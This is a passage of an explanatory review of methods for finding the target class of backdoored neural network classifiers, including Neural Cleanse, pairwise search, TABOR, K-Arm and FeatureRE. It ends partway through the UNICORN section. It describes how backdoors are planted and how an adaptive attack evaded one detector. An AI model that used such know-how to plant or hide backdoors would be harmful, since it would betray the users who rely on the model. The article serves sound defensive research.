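# Finding the target class of a backdoored neural network: internal paths and trigger reconstruction

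## What does it mean to find a backdoor's target class?

A backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is hidden behaviour that makes a neural network give an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. The network works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests do not expose the backdoor. Most work on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In these networks, the attacker's chosen output is one of the classes, called the target class. Someone who has downloaded a suspect classifier and knows the target class can distrust the network when it predicts that class and perhaps keep using its other predictions, or they can retrain the network to ignore the trigger.

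### How a classifier decides, and how a backdoor gets in

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, divide a classifier into a backbone and a head. The backbone is a long stack of layers that turns an image's pixels into latent features, a list of numbers (512 of them in the common network ResNet18). The head turns the latent features into one raw score per class, called a logit. If the head is a single linear layer, the logit of class *i* is

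$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{h} + b_i$$

where **h** holds the latent features, **w**ᵢ the class's weights and *b*ᵢ a constant. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. An attacker therefore needs the target class's logit to come out on top whenever the trigger is present, and needs the logits to stay much as they were otherwise.

The classic way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) reproduced this attack in *Neural Cleanse* on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They pasted a white square of 4 by 4 pixels into the bottom right corner of some training images, relabelled those images as a randomly chosen target digit, and trained the network as usual. The network then put 99.9% of test images with the square into the target class. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.54%, against 98.88% for a network trained on unpoisoned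 data, a gap too small to raise suspicion.

Stamping a patch on an image has a simple formula:

$$\hat{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

Here *x* is the image, *p* is the patch pattern, *m* is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The size of the trigger is the sum of the mask's values, which is 16 for the white square. The attack success rate is the share of stamped images that the network assigns to the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) computes this rate over images from every class except the target, since images that already belong to the target class would inflate it.

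An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data, so even a perfect audit of that data would miss some backdoors. An attacker who has the finished network can edit its weights directly, and Yu and colleagues cite a method that plants a backdoor in a 200-class network in 73.3 milliseconds without any data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a rarer method, in which the attacker builds the backdoor into the network's architecture, for instance through a malicious activation function.

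### One target class, or several

In the white-square example, the network classifies any digit carrying the trigger as the target digit. This is an all-to-one attack, which most detection methods assume. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the input's original class, so a 3 with the trigger might be classified as a 4, a 4 as a 5, and so on. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) treats both attacks as special cases of a set of (source class, target class) pairs that share one trigger. A network with *K* classes has *K*(*K* − 1) possible pairs, which is 90 for ten classes and 1,806 for 43. When a backdoor has more than one target class, the defender has to recover these pairs.

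A trigger can also work on only one source class. Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, built such networks. It stamped the trigger on images of the source class and changed their labels, then stamped it on images of other classes and left their labels alone. The networks learned to respond to the combination of trigger and source class. Some contained up to four such triggers, each with its own source and target.

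In clean-label poisoning, the attacker poisons only images that really belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels, so the training data has no obvious mislabeling like the 7 labeled 4 in the digits above. According to *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker may also perturb these images to remove the features that normally identify the class, so that the network learns the trigger instead. The trained network still classifies triggered inputs from other classes as the target class, so a defender who never sees the training data faces much the same search.

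### What the defender has to work with

TrojAI concentrated on inspecting networks after training because, as Reese and colleagues explain, many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained. Under the usual assumptions, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues set out, the defender does not know whether there was an attack, has no information about the trigger and cannot see the training set. The defender also has no clean network for the same task, because if they had one, they could use it instead. Most methods allow the defender a few clean inputs from every class, and Xiang and colleagues needed only 10 or 20 images per class. Data-free methods, such as the one in *MM-BD*, use no real inputs.

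Of these restrictions, the lack of a clean network affects detection most. A defender who had several known clean networks could measure how they normally behave and set an alarm level from that. Without them, the defender can only compare each class with the other classes of the same network. Published methods don't always follow this restriction. The detector of Yu and colleagues needs no images, but they set its alarm level using 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks that they had trained for the purpose.

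### Two questions, and why one answer is not enough

Yu and colleagues say the defender must determine whether a network is backdoored and, if so, which class is the target. Some detectors address only the first question. One family trains a second classifier on many clean and backdoored networks, and this classifier answers yes or no without identifying a class. The recent detector BARBIE also gives only a verdict on the whole network, and TrojAI's detection rounds required only that.

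A defender can correctly detect a backdoor but name the wrong target class. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with "positive" as the target. A simple score based on the model's confidence was higher for "negative", so a defender relying on it would have named the wrong class. It is just as easy to mistake a clean network for a backdoored one, because some class always has the highest score.

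Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, ran a competition with a separate track for each question, using backdoors designed to be hard to detect. They measured detection by the probability, in percent, that a backdoored network scores higher than a clean one, so that guessing gives 50. For the target class they measured plain accuracy, where guessing would give about 6%. Two of their baseline methods were nearly tied on detection: MNTD, a trained classifier of networks, reached 63.4, and ABS, which looks for compromised neurons, reached 62.9. On naming the target, ABS was right for 41.6% of networks and MNTD for 28.6%. The two tracks used different networks, so the figures do not convert into one another, but a near-tie on one question and a wide gap on the other suggest that the two abilities are at least partly separate. (The winning entries scored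 99.98 on detection and 98.6% on the target.)

A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored networks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean networks that it flags. Wang, Xiang and colleagues count a detection as successful only if the detector also names the right target class, as do Li and colleagues. BARBIE's true positive rate cannot include that condition, so it measures success at an easier task than a rate that does.

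### Scoring the classes and looking for an outlier

Li and colleagues observe that many methods that name a class compute a score for each class, then check whether one score is far from the rest. *Neural Cleanse* scores each class by the size of the smallest patch that makes the network assign images to that class. Other methods use how confident the network can become in a class, or the internal path that leads to it.

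To decide what counts as far out of line, Wang, Yao and colleagues use the anomaly index. For a class with score *s*,

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the scores' distances from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed. Wang, Yao and colleagues flag any class whose index is above 2 and whose score is on the suspicious side of the median, which for patch sizes is below it.

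An invented example with ten classes shows the arithmetic. The scores are patch sizes in pixels.

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 62 | 55 | 70 | 58 | 14 | 66 | 74 | 48 | 64 | 58 |
| Distance from median | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 46 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Anomaly index | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

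The median size is 60 and the median distance from it is 5.5, so one unit of the index is 1.4826 × 5.5, or about 8.2 pixels. Class 4 is 5.6 units below the median, and the detector flags it as the target.

The ordinary mean and standard deviation would work less well here because the outlier distorts both. In the example, class 4 is only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, and with ten classes no score can exceed 3. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) explains that the median tolerates bad values in up to half the data. But in an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so the median is itself the score of a target class, and there may be no outlier.

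The cut-off of 2 is a convention, and some papers use others. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) uses cut-offs of 7 and 3, but defines its score without the factor 1.4826, so these equal about 4.7 and 2.0 on the scale used here. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a detector for models that link images and text, uses a default cut-off of 2 with a score based on the mean and standard deviation, and recommends calibrating the threshold when labelled example networks are available.

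### Why the number of classes matters

Wang, Yao and colleagues justify the cut-off of 2 by noting that a value beyond it has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. That reasoning applies to a single class, but a detector examines every class and reacts to the most extreme value.

Suppose, as an idealisation, that the scores of a clean network are independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are known exactly. Each class then has a 2.28% chance of scoring more than 2 standard deviations below the mean, and the chance that at least one of *K* classes does so is 1 − 0.9772ᴷ. This is about 21% for 10 classes and about 63% for 43, the number in the widely used traffic-sign dataset GTSRB.

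Real scores are neither independent nor normal, and the results in *Neural Cleanse* fit this calculation only in part. In a backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the true target but also 23 clean classes, close to the roughly 29 false alarms the calculation gives. But in the clean version of that network, no class scored above 2 for having an unusually small patch, although the calculation makes at least one such false alarm almost certain. Part of the reason for the mismatch may be that patch sizes cannot be negative and their distribution is lopsided.

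One remedy is to raise the cut-off as the number of scores grows. Xiang and colleagues set the cut-off so that, under the same normal assumption, the largest of *N* clean scores exceeds it 5% of the time. Their formula gives a cut-off of about 2.57 for 10 scores and 3.04 for 43.

The order-statistic p-value builds the number of classes into the test itself. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis used an early form of it in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019). In the version that Wang, Xiang and colleagues use, a high score is suspicious. The detector sets aside the largest score, fits a distribution *G* to the scores of the other *K* − 1 classes, and computes

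$$p = 1 - G(\text{largest score})^{K-1}$$

*G*(largest score) is the probability that one ordinary class would score below the suspect. Raising it to the power *K* − 1 gives the probability that *K* − 1 independent classes would all score below the suspect, and the p-value *p* is one minus that. If *p* is below 0.05, the detector reports a backdoor and identifies the class with the largest score as the target. A suspect at the 99th percentile of *G* has a p-value of 0.09 among 10 classes and 0.34 among 43, so the detector would not report a backdoor in either case.

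The two tests can disagree. If class 4 in the example needed a patch of 43 pixels instead of 14, its anomaly index would be 2.1, and the fixed cut-off would flag it. But a one-sided test for unusually small patches, using a normal distribution fitted to the other nine sizes, would give a p-value of about 0.08, which is too high to count as a detection.

In theory the p-value fixes the false positive rate at 5%, but that depends on *G*, which is fitted to only nine points. Li and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold when there are fewer than five classes. *L-RED* (2020) computes the p-value with *G* raised to the power *K* instead of *K* − 1, which makes little difference with ten or more classes.

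Measured false-alarm rates run well above the nominal 5%. Xiang and colleagues set several detectors to that rate and ran them on clean networks. *Neural Cleanse* flagged 40% of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and 10% of those trained on GTSRB. PT-RED, an earlier detector that applies an order-statistic test to pairs of classes, flagged 30% and 80%, respectively. Their own method, with the adjusted cut-off, flagged 10% on both. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only ten clean networks, so each network accounts for ten percentage points. Even so, *Neural Cleanse* raised more false alarms with 10 classes than with 43, the reverse of what the idealised calculation predicts. The spread of clean-class scores seems to matter at least as much as the number of classes, and that spread depends on what a method scores.

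## How does reconstructing a trigger point to the target class?

Trigger reconstruction uses optimisation to search for a change that makes the network assign inputs to a given class. The defender runs the search once for every class, and a class that needs a much smaller change than the rest is probably the target. *Neural Cleanse* is the standard version. Tao, Shen and colleagues note in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) that most other reconstruction methods build on it.

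### A shortcut into the target class

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as dividing the space of all images into regions, one per class. In a clean network, an image has to change a lot to cross into another region, because it has to take on features of the new class. A backdoor adds a shortcut from every other region into the target class's region. Suppose that making every other digit pass for a 7 normally takes about 60 altered pixels. If an attacker has trained the network to classify any image containing a certain 16-pixel square as a 7, then altering those 16 pixels is enough, whatever the original digit.

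Let δₜ be the size of the smallest change that moves images of all other classes into class *t*, and let |*T*| be the size of the attacker's trigger for *t*. Then

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \delta_i \quad \text{for every clean class } i$$

Because the trigger works on every image, δₜ cannot exceed |*T*|. The method also assumes that |*T*| is far smaller than the clean classes' δ, which means assuming that the attacker kept the trigger small to avoid notice and that no clean class happens to have a shortcut of its own.

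The same change has to work on many images. A tiny change tailored to one image can often make even a clean network assign that image to another class, so a search on one image would provide little evidence of a backdoor.

### The search, class by class

For a candidate class *t*, Wang and colleagues look for a mask *m* and a pattern *p*, the same two ingredients that an attacker uses to stamp a patch on an image:

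$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t,\; f((1-m) \odot x + m \odot p)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here *X* is a set of clean images, *f* is the network, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives class *t* a high probability. The size of the patch is ‖*m*‖₁. The mask's values can be anything from 0 to 1, so that gradient descent can grow or shrink the patch in small steps.

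The weight λ sets how much patch size counts in the search relative to success. If λ is too small, the patch works but is larger than necessary, and if λ is too large, the patch shrinks until it stops working. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search to keep more than 99% of the images classified as *t*. This also makes patch sizes comparable across classes, since every patch must meet the same success threshold.

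The defender then applies the anomaly index to the patch sizes of all the classes. In a published run on a backdoored traffic-sign network with 43 classes, the median patch size was 64.47 pixels, and one unit of the index was 13.24 pixels. Class 33 needed a patch of only 16.12 pixels, so its index was (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24, or 3.65. The usual cut-off of 2 flags any class with a patch smaller than about 38 pixels, and class 33 was the only one.

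### What the original experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four with the white-square attack, using a square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier attack. Its inventors had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons strongly, then retrained the network to link those neurons to the target class.

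The table compares the planted and reconstructed triggers, with sizes in pixels. For the last column, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each trigger, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set.

| Network | Classes | Planted trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
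| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Faces, neuron attack with a square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Faces, neuron attack with a watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method flagged the true target in every backdoored network. The only clean classes it flagged were 23 in the YouTube Face network and one in the network with the square neuron trigger.

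In the two neuron-attack networks, the reconstructed patch led to the correct target class even though it looked different from the real trigger, was in a different part of the image, was six to eleven times smaller, and relied on mostly different neurons. A defender can therefore learn the target without recovering the trigger, but this helps less with repair than with detection. When Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons in the square-trigger network that responded most to the reconstructed patch, that patch's success rate fell to 10.1%, while the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

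They also looked for cases where the method fails. In traffic-sign networks, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, when the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14, the patch reconstructed for the target class was as big as those for clean classes, so the target no longer stood out. Planting separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 classes also defeated the outlier test. Every target class still needed a smaller patch than any clean class, but there were too many small patches for any of them to count as an anomaly. Using nine different triggers for one target caused less trouble. One run recovered only one of the nine, but a single trigger is enough to identify the class.

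The main practical drawback is the search time, which was 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube Face network, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of the classes settled after about ten iterations, so they finished the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest patches at that point and for 100 random classes used to calculate the median and spread. The shorter search took 1.3 hours and still found the target.

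### Searching every pair of classes

*Neural Cleanse* looks for a small patch that works on images from all the other classes. If the attacker's trigger works only on images from one source class, there may be no small patch that does this. Wang and colleagues suggested running a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, and did so successfully on one digit-recognition network. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, relies entirely on this pairwise search.

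For each source class *s* and target class *t*, they look for the smallest perturbation *v* that, when added to the images of class *s*, sends at least a share π of them to *t*:

$$\min_v \; \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+v)=t\big] \ge \pi$$

*D*ₛ is the set of clean images from class *s*, and the sum counts those that end up in *t*. Since a count has no useful gradient, the search starts from *v* = 0 and raises the average probability of class *t* step by step, stopping when the share of images that end up in *t* reaches π, set at 80%. The search uses no mask or explicit penalty on size, and the perturbation stays small because the search stops early.

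The method runs one search for each of the *K*(*K* − 1) pairs. It takes the reciprocal of each perturbation's size, so that suspiciously small perturbations give large values, and then computes an order-statistic p-value over all the pairs. An attack with one target can affect up to *K* − 1 pairs, one for each possible source, so the method leaves out the *K* − 1 largest reciprocals when it fits the distribution for normal pairs. With ten classes, this leaves 81 of the 90 values. When Xiang, Miller and Kesidis fitted the distribution to all 90 values instead, detection of backdoors with a single source class fell from 92% to below 50%.

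They compared the method with *Neural Cleanse* on CIFAR-10, using 25 networks of each kind. The triggers were either four slightly altered pixels or a chessboard pattern too faint to see.

| Networks | Pairwise search | *Neural Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 92% detected | 36% detected |
| Chessboard, one source class | 92% detected | 16% detected |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 100% detected | 100% detected |
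| Clean | 100% cleared | 84% cleared |

The two chessboard rows are the most informative because the trigger is the same in both. *Neural Cleanse* found every backdoor when the attacker used nine source classes and missed most of them when the attacker used one, so the faintness of the trigger cannot explain the failures. The pairwise method was also held to a stricter standard, since a correct result required both a correct source and the target, while *Neural Cleanse* needed only the target. However, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis ran *Neural Cleanse* with a fixed λ and an 80% success requirement instead of its original settings. A variant that measured patches by a different norm did better on the single-source backdoors, at 56% and 64%, but correctly identified only 72% of the clean networks as clean.

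The source class is harder to identify than the target class. The attacker had poisoned these networks only with pictures of cars labelled as trucks, but the trigger often made the networks classify images from other classes as trucks too. Whenever the method gave the wrong source class, the real trigger also caused more than 88% of that class's images to be classified as trucks.

The pairwise search failed on patch triggers because a perturbation added to the pixels poorly imitates a patch that replaces them. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis solved this by moving the search from the pixels to the output of the network's first layer.

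The 90 pairwise searches took 698 seconds in total, compared with 912 for the ten *Neural Cleanse* searches. Each pairwise search uses images from one class, while each *Neural Cleanse* search in this comparison used images from nine, so one step of every search takes the same total computation with either method. The pairwise method finished sooner because moving one class takes fewer steps than moving nine. But this result depends on *Neural Cleanse* using more images as the number of classes grows. If each search uses a fixed number of images, the computation grows with the number of searches, and a network with 1,000 classes needs 999,000 pairwise searches.

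### Changing the penalty: TABOR

A search may miss the smallest patch because gradient descent can settle on a local optimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves even though a much better one exists. In *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Guo, Wang and colleagues found that many such solutions were too large and did not overlap the real trigger, while correct solutions often covered the trigger but included extra pixels. Their method, TABOR, changes three parts of *Neural Cleanse*.

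It begins by replacing the size penalty with

$$R = \lambda_1 E(m) + \lambda_2 E\big((1-m) \odot p\big)$$

where *E* adds the sum of the absolute values to the square root of the sum of the squares. The λ₁ term discourages large masks, and the λ₂ term discourages colour in the pattern outside the mask.

TABOR then prunes the result. A further optimisation looks for the smallest part of the stamped images that still makes the network answer *t*, which gives a trimmed mask *m̂*. The outlier test uses a new score instead of patch size:

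$$A = \log\frac{\lVert m \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{m} \rVert_1}{d^2} - \log a$$

Here *d* is the width of the image in pixels and *a* is the attack success rate of the reconstructed trigger. A real trigger should lose little when pruned and work on nearly every image, so a low score is suspicious.

Guo, Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored networks on each of five datasets, varying the trigger's shape, size and position. The table shows the number of networks, out of 20, in which each method flagged the true target, whether or not it also flagged other classes. The middle column applies TABOR's score to the patches that *Neural Cleanse* had reconstructed.

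| Dataset | *Neural Cleanse* | With TABOR's score | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| LFW (faces) | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| YouTube Face | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Total of 100 | 54 | 82 | 100 |

Changing only the score accounts for more than half of the improvement, so *Neural Cleanse* had often reconstructed something useful that its score did not detect. The full method also flagged at least one clean class in 11 of the 100 networks, compared with one network when only the score changed. On the face dataset LFW, TABOR identified all 20 targets, although its reconstructed triggers overlapped poorly with the real ones (0.26, where 1 is a perfect match).

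The evidence on false alarms is limited because there was only one clean network per dataset. TABOR flagged none of the five, while *Neural Cleanse* wrongly flagged the GTSRB and ImageNet networks. TABOR is two to three times slower than *Neural Cleanse*.

### Changing the optimisation: one variable up, one down

Tao and colleagues blame the local optima on the product of mask and pattern, *m* ⊙ *p*. The best choice of each depends on the other, so the search has to adjust both at once and often gets stuck. It also tends to leave many small mask values that it cannot remove. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, a *Neural Cleanse* trigger that turned planes into dogs altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them slightly, and worked on 66% of images. Tao and colleagues found a trigger that altered 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

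They drop the mask and give each pixel two variables, *b*⁺ for brightening and *b*⁻ for darkening:

$$\hat{x} = \text{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{+} + 1\big) - \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{-} + 1\big)\Big)$$

The clip keeps pixel values in their legal range. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, so each bracket flattens out at 0 when its variable is very negative. This lets a pixel stay at "no change", and the penalty, a sum of similar tanh terms, pushes most pixels there. If each pixel instead had a single tanh running from full darkening to full brightening, "no change" would be at the steepest point of the curve, where the search would rarely settle.

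On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, whose images have about 50,000 pixels, the new triggers altered between 432 and 822 pixels, while those of *Neural Cleanse* altered more than 25,000. The new triggers had an average success rate of 62%, compared with 42% for *Neural Cleanse*, and each search took about four minutes instead of nine.

These figures come from clean networks, however, so they show that the optimiser searches better but not that it separates target classes from clean ones. A better search also shrinks the patches of clean classes. In a direct test of detection on 300 networks from the TrojAI programme, the new optimiser raised a scanner's accuracy, which was already close to 90%, by only 2%. It made a larger difference on four networks whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. *Neural Cleanse* gave them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, below the cut-off, and the new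 method gave them between 2.25 and 3.15.

### Changing the schedule: K-Arm

*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents K-Arm, the scanner that Tao and colleagues improved. K-Arm is designed for networks with many classes. It keeps the mask, the pattern and the size penalty, but changes which search gets the computing time.

Stopping weak candidates early, as Wang and colleagues did, can discard the target. In one TrojAI network with 14 classes, the time limit allowed only five classes to continue after ten steps, when the target's patch was still larger than most of the others. In another network, the target's patch remained larger than many others until the fifth round of the search. Across the first four rounds of TrojAI, early selection of this kind was right about only 58% of networks.

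K-Arm treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each class is an arm, and so is each pair of source and target, which makes *N*² arms for *N* classes, or 529 for 23. The scanner first gives every arm two rounds of optimisation. It then works on one arm at a time, favouring those whose patches are small and still shrinking, with some randomness so that any arm can be picked again. The patch for a clean class often shrinks quickly and then stalls, which lowers that class's priority so that the scanner can turn to the true target. The process ends when a patch is small enough or time runs out.

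Shen and colleagues found that K-Arm's accuracy on more than 4,000 TrojAI networks was 31 percentage points higher than that of *Neural Cleanse* and 20 points higher than that of ABS, which looks for compromised neurons. The TrojAI task was only to decide whether a network had a backdoor, so these gains don't measure how often K-Arm identified the right target class.

### When a clean class has a small trigger

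A better search cannot remove false alarms when a clean class really has a shortcut. Shen and colleagues give the example of a dog's nose pasted onto pictures of cats, which may make a clean network classify them as dogs. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) show a CIFAR-10 case where *Neural Cleanse* reconstructed a "trigger" for the airplane class with almost perfect success, although no attacker had planted one. The pattern looked like an airplane, and the network classified it as one.

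They connect such cases to universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that mislead a normally trained network on many images. A search for these perturbations minimises the same loss as *Neural Cleanse*, so the loss does not distinguish them from a planted trigger. Size does not reliably distinguish them either. Tao and colleagues made a clean ImageNet network classify 70% of sea turtle pictures as "kangaroo" by altering 822 pixels, not many more than the 576 in the square trigger that Wang and colleagues planted in face images of the same resolution. The turtle trigger had to work on only one source class, which is easier, so false alarms are a particular concern for pairwise searches.

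Xiang, Miller and Kesidis correct for classes that the network already confuses. If it mistakes 10% of cats for dogs before any change, the search for a cat-to-dog perturbation has a head start. They record how the share of misclassified images grows with the size of the perturbation, fit a curve, and extend it back to zero to estimate the size of this head start. They then add the estimate to the perturbation's size, which makes the pair less suspicious. The correction changed little in their experiments, and they concede that two classes can look alike even if the network doesn't often confuse them.

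K-Arm instead checks for small patches in both directions between two classes. If the classes resemble each other, one small patch should make the network classify images of the first as the second, and another should do the reverse. In a clean TrojAI network, Shen and colleagues found small patches in both directions between two similar traffic signs, where *Neural Cleanse* and ABS had both reported a backdoor. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. In a network with a backdoor from class 13 to class 1, a tiny patch moved all the images of class 13 to class 1, but moving images of class 1 to class 13 was much harder.

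The calibration that Lukas and Kerschbaum propose uses a repaired copy of the suspect network. They make the copy by retraining the network on a small set of trusted images, in a way that changes its latent features as much as possible while keeping its accuracy and most of its weights close to the original. The copy should lose the backdoor but keep the ordinary weaknesses of the original. For each class *c*, they then search for a trigger *T* that minimises

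$$\ell\big(c,\; f(x+T)\big) + \ell\big(y,\; f_{\text{repaired}}(x+T)\big)$$

where *y* is the image's true class. The trigger has to make the original network answer *c* while the repaired copy still gives the right answer. A picture of an airplane fails this test, because it looks like an airplane to both networks. A planted trigger can pass it. The anomaly score for each class compares the two networks' results on the same stamped images, and the highest score becomes the score of the whole network.

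Lukas and Kerschbaum measured how well this score ranks backdoored networks above clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against patch triggers, it did better than *Neural Cleanse* at every level of poisoning they tried. Across six kinds of attack, the results were between 0.65 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they were at least 0.95 for four of the six, but with only three networks per setting. The worst ImageNet result was 0.55, for a trigger that was itself an adversarial perturbation. Such a trigger may exploit a weakness that the repaired copy shares, in which case the calibration would discard it along with the airplane. These results also measure only how well the score detects backdoored networks, not how often the class with the highest score is the true target.

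## What if the trigger is not a small patch?

BadNets stamps a patch on an image, but other attacks alter the image in different ways. WaNet warps the whole picture slightly, and filter attacks recolour it, for instance with an Instagram filter. Blend mixes a faint second picture into every pixel, BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels, and the input-aware dynamic attack (IAD) generates a different trigger for each image. Searching for the smallest patch fails to find the target class for several of these triggers, so researchers moved the search from pixels to latent features.

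### Why mask size stops being informative

*Neural Cleanse* relies on the attacker's trigger being small, but a blended trigger is not. If the attacker mixes in a picture at 15% strength, the mask is 0.15 at every pixel, or about 154 in total for a 32 by 32 image. In the traffic-sign network described earlier, the median class needed a patch with a mask total of only 64, so the size of the attacker's trigger no longer guarantees that the target class will stand out.

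No single mask and pattern can reproduce a warp, because each pixel's new value depends on the pixels around it, so the change differs from image to image. A search may still find a patch that leads to the target class, but it need not be small. A mask and pattern can at best approximate a colour filter, and only if the mask covers the whole image.

*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) measured how well the triggers reconstructed by *Neural Cleanse* worked on new images. The success rate was 92% for a patch and 91% for a blend, but between 64% and 74% for three filters, 62% for WaNet and 56% for BppAttack. Blending is thus less of a problem than its mask size suggests, probably because a small part of the blended picture is enough to activate the backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* does worse on triggers whose effect on the pixels depends on the image.

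### FeatureRE: a region that triggered inputs share

Warped images have little in common pixel by pixel, but the network assigns them all to the same class, so they must produce a common signal somewhere inside it. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei et al., 2022) bases its detector, FeatureRE, on this idea. FeatureRE splits the network into a part *A*, which turns an image into latent features, and a part *B*, which turns those features into class scores. By default, *A* ends at the last convolutional layer.

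Suppose that *A* produced only three numbers, and that the network chose the target class whenever the third was close to 8, whatever the other two were. All triggered inputs would then lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. Wang, Mei and colleagues call this sheet a hyperplane, and in general they describe it as

$$H = \{a : r \odot a = r \odot u\}$$

where *a* is a set of latent features, *r* is a mask that selects the features used by the backdoor, and *u* holds the values that those features take when the trigger is present. To check the idea, they backdoored networks with six attacks and picked out the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor. Most triggered images produced similar activation in these neurons, and clean images did not.

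For each candidate class *t*, FeatureRE solves

$$\min_{F,\,r} \; \ell\big(t,\; B((1-r)\odot a + r \odot u)\big), \qquad u = \text{mean}\big(r \odot A(F(X))\big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \lVert F(X) - X\rVert \le \tau_1, \quad \text{std}\big(r \odot A(F(X))\big) \le \tau_2, \quad \lVert r \rVert \le \tau_3$$

*X* is a small set of clean images, and *a* is the latent features of one of them. *F* is a U-Net, a network that outputs an altered version of its input image, and it stands in for the trigger. The loss is small when replacing the selected features of a clean image with *u* makes the classifier output *t*.

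The first constraint keeps the altered images close to the originals. The second makes the selected features nearly the same for every altered image, so that they lie close to the hyperplane. The third limits the mask to 5% of the latent features. The method needs *F* because latent features, unlike pixels, have no natural range. Without *F*, the search could return values that no real image produces.

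*Neural Cleanse* fixes the success rate and compares sizes. FeatureRE instead limits the sizes and reports *t* as a target if the reconstructed trigger works more than 80% of the time. This threshold is absolute, so no class has to be an outlier, which helps when there are many targets. FeatureRE flagged nine of ten networks with an all-to-all backdoor.

Wang, Mei and colleagues tested 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks per attack, using ten clean images per class. FeatureRE flagged all 20 BadNets networks, 18 with filter triggers, 18 with WaNet and 19 with IAD. It wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. K-Arm, the scanner that divides its search time among classes, also flagged all 20 BadNets networks, but it flagged none with filter triggers, only 9 with WaNet and only 2 with IAD.

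Average accuracy was 86.5% when *A* ended at the ninth convolutional layer and 94.75% when it ended at the last, where benign and backdoor features are better separated. An attacker who knows the method can train the network to mix the two kinds of features. This cut FeatureRE's accuracy on BadNets from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%, which a user might notice.

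### UNICORN: searching for the space as well

UNICORN, from the same group, keeps the mask and pattern but lets them act on a transformed version of the image:

$$\tilde{x} = \psi\big((1-m)\odot \varphi(x) + m \odot p\big)$$

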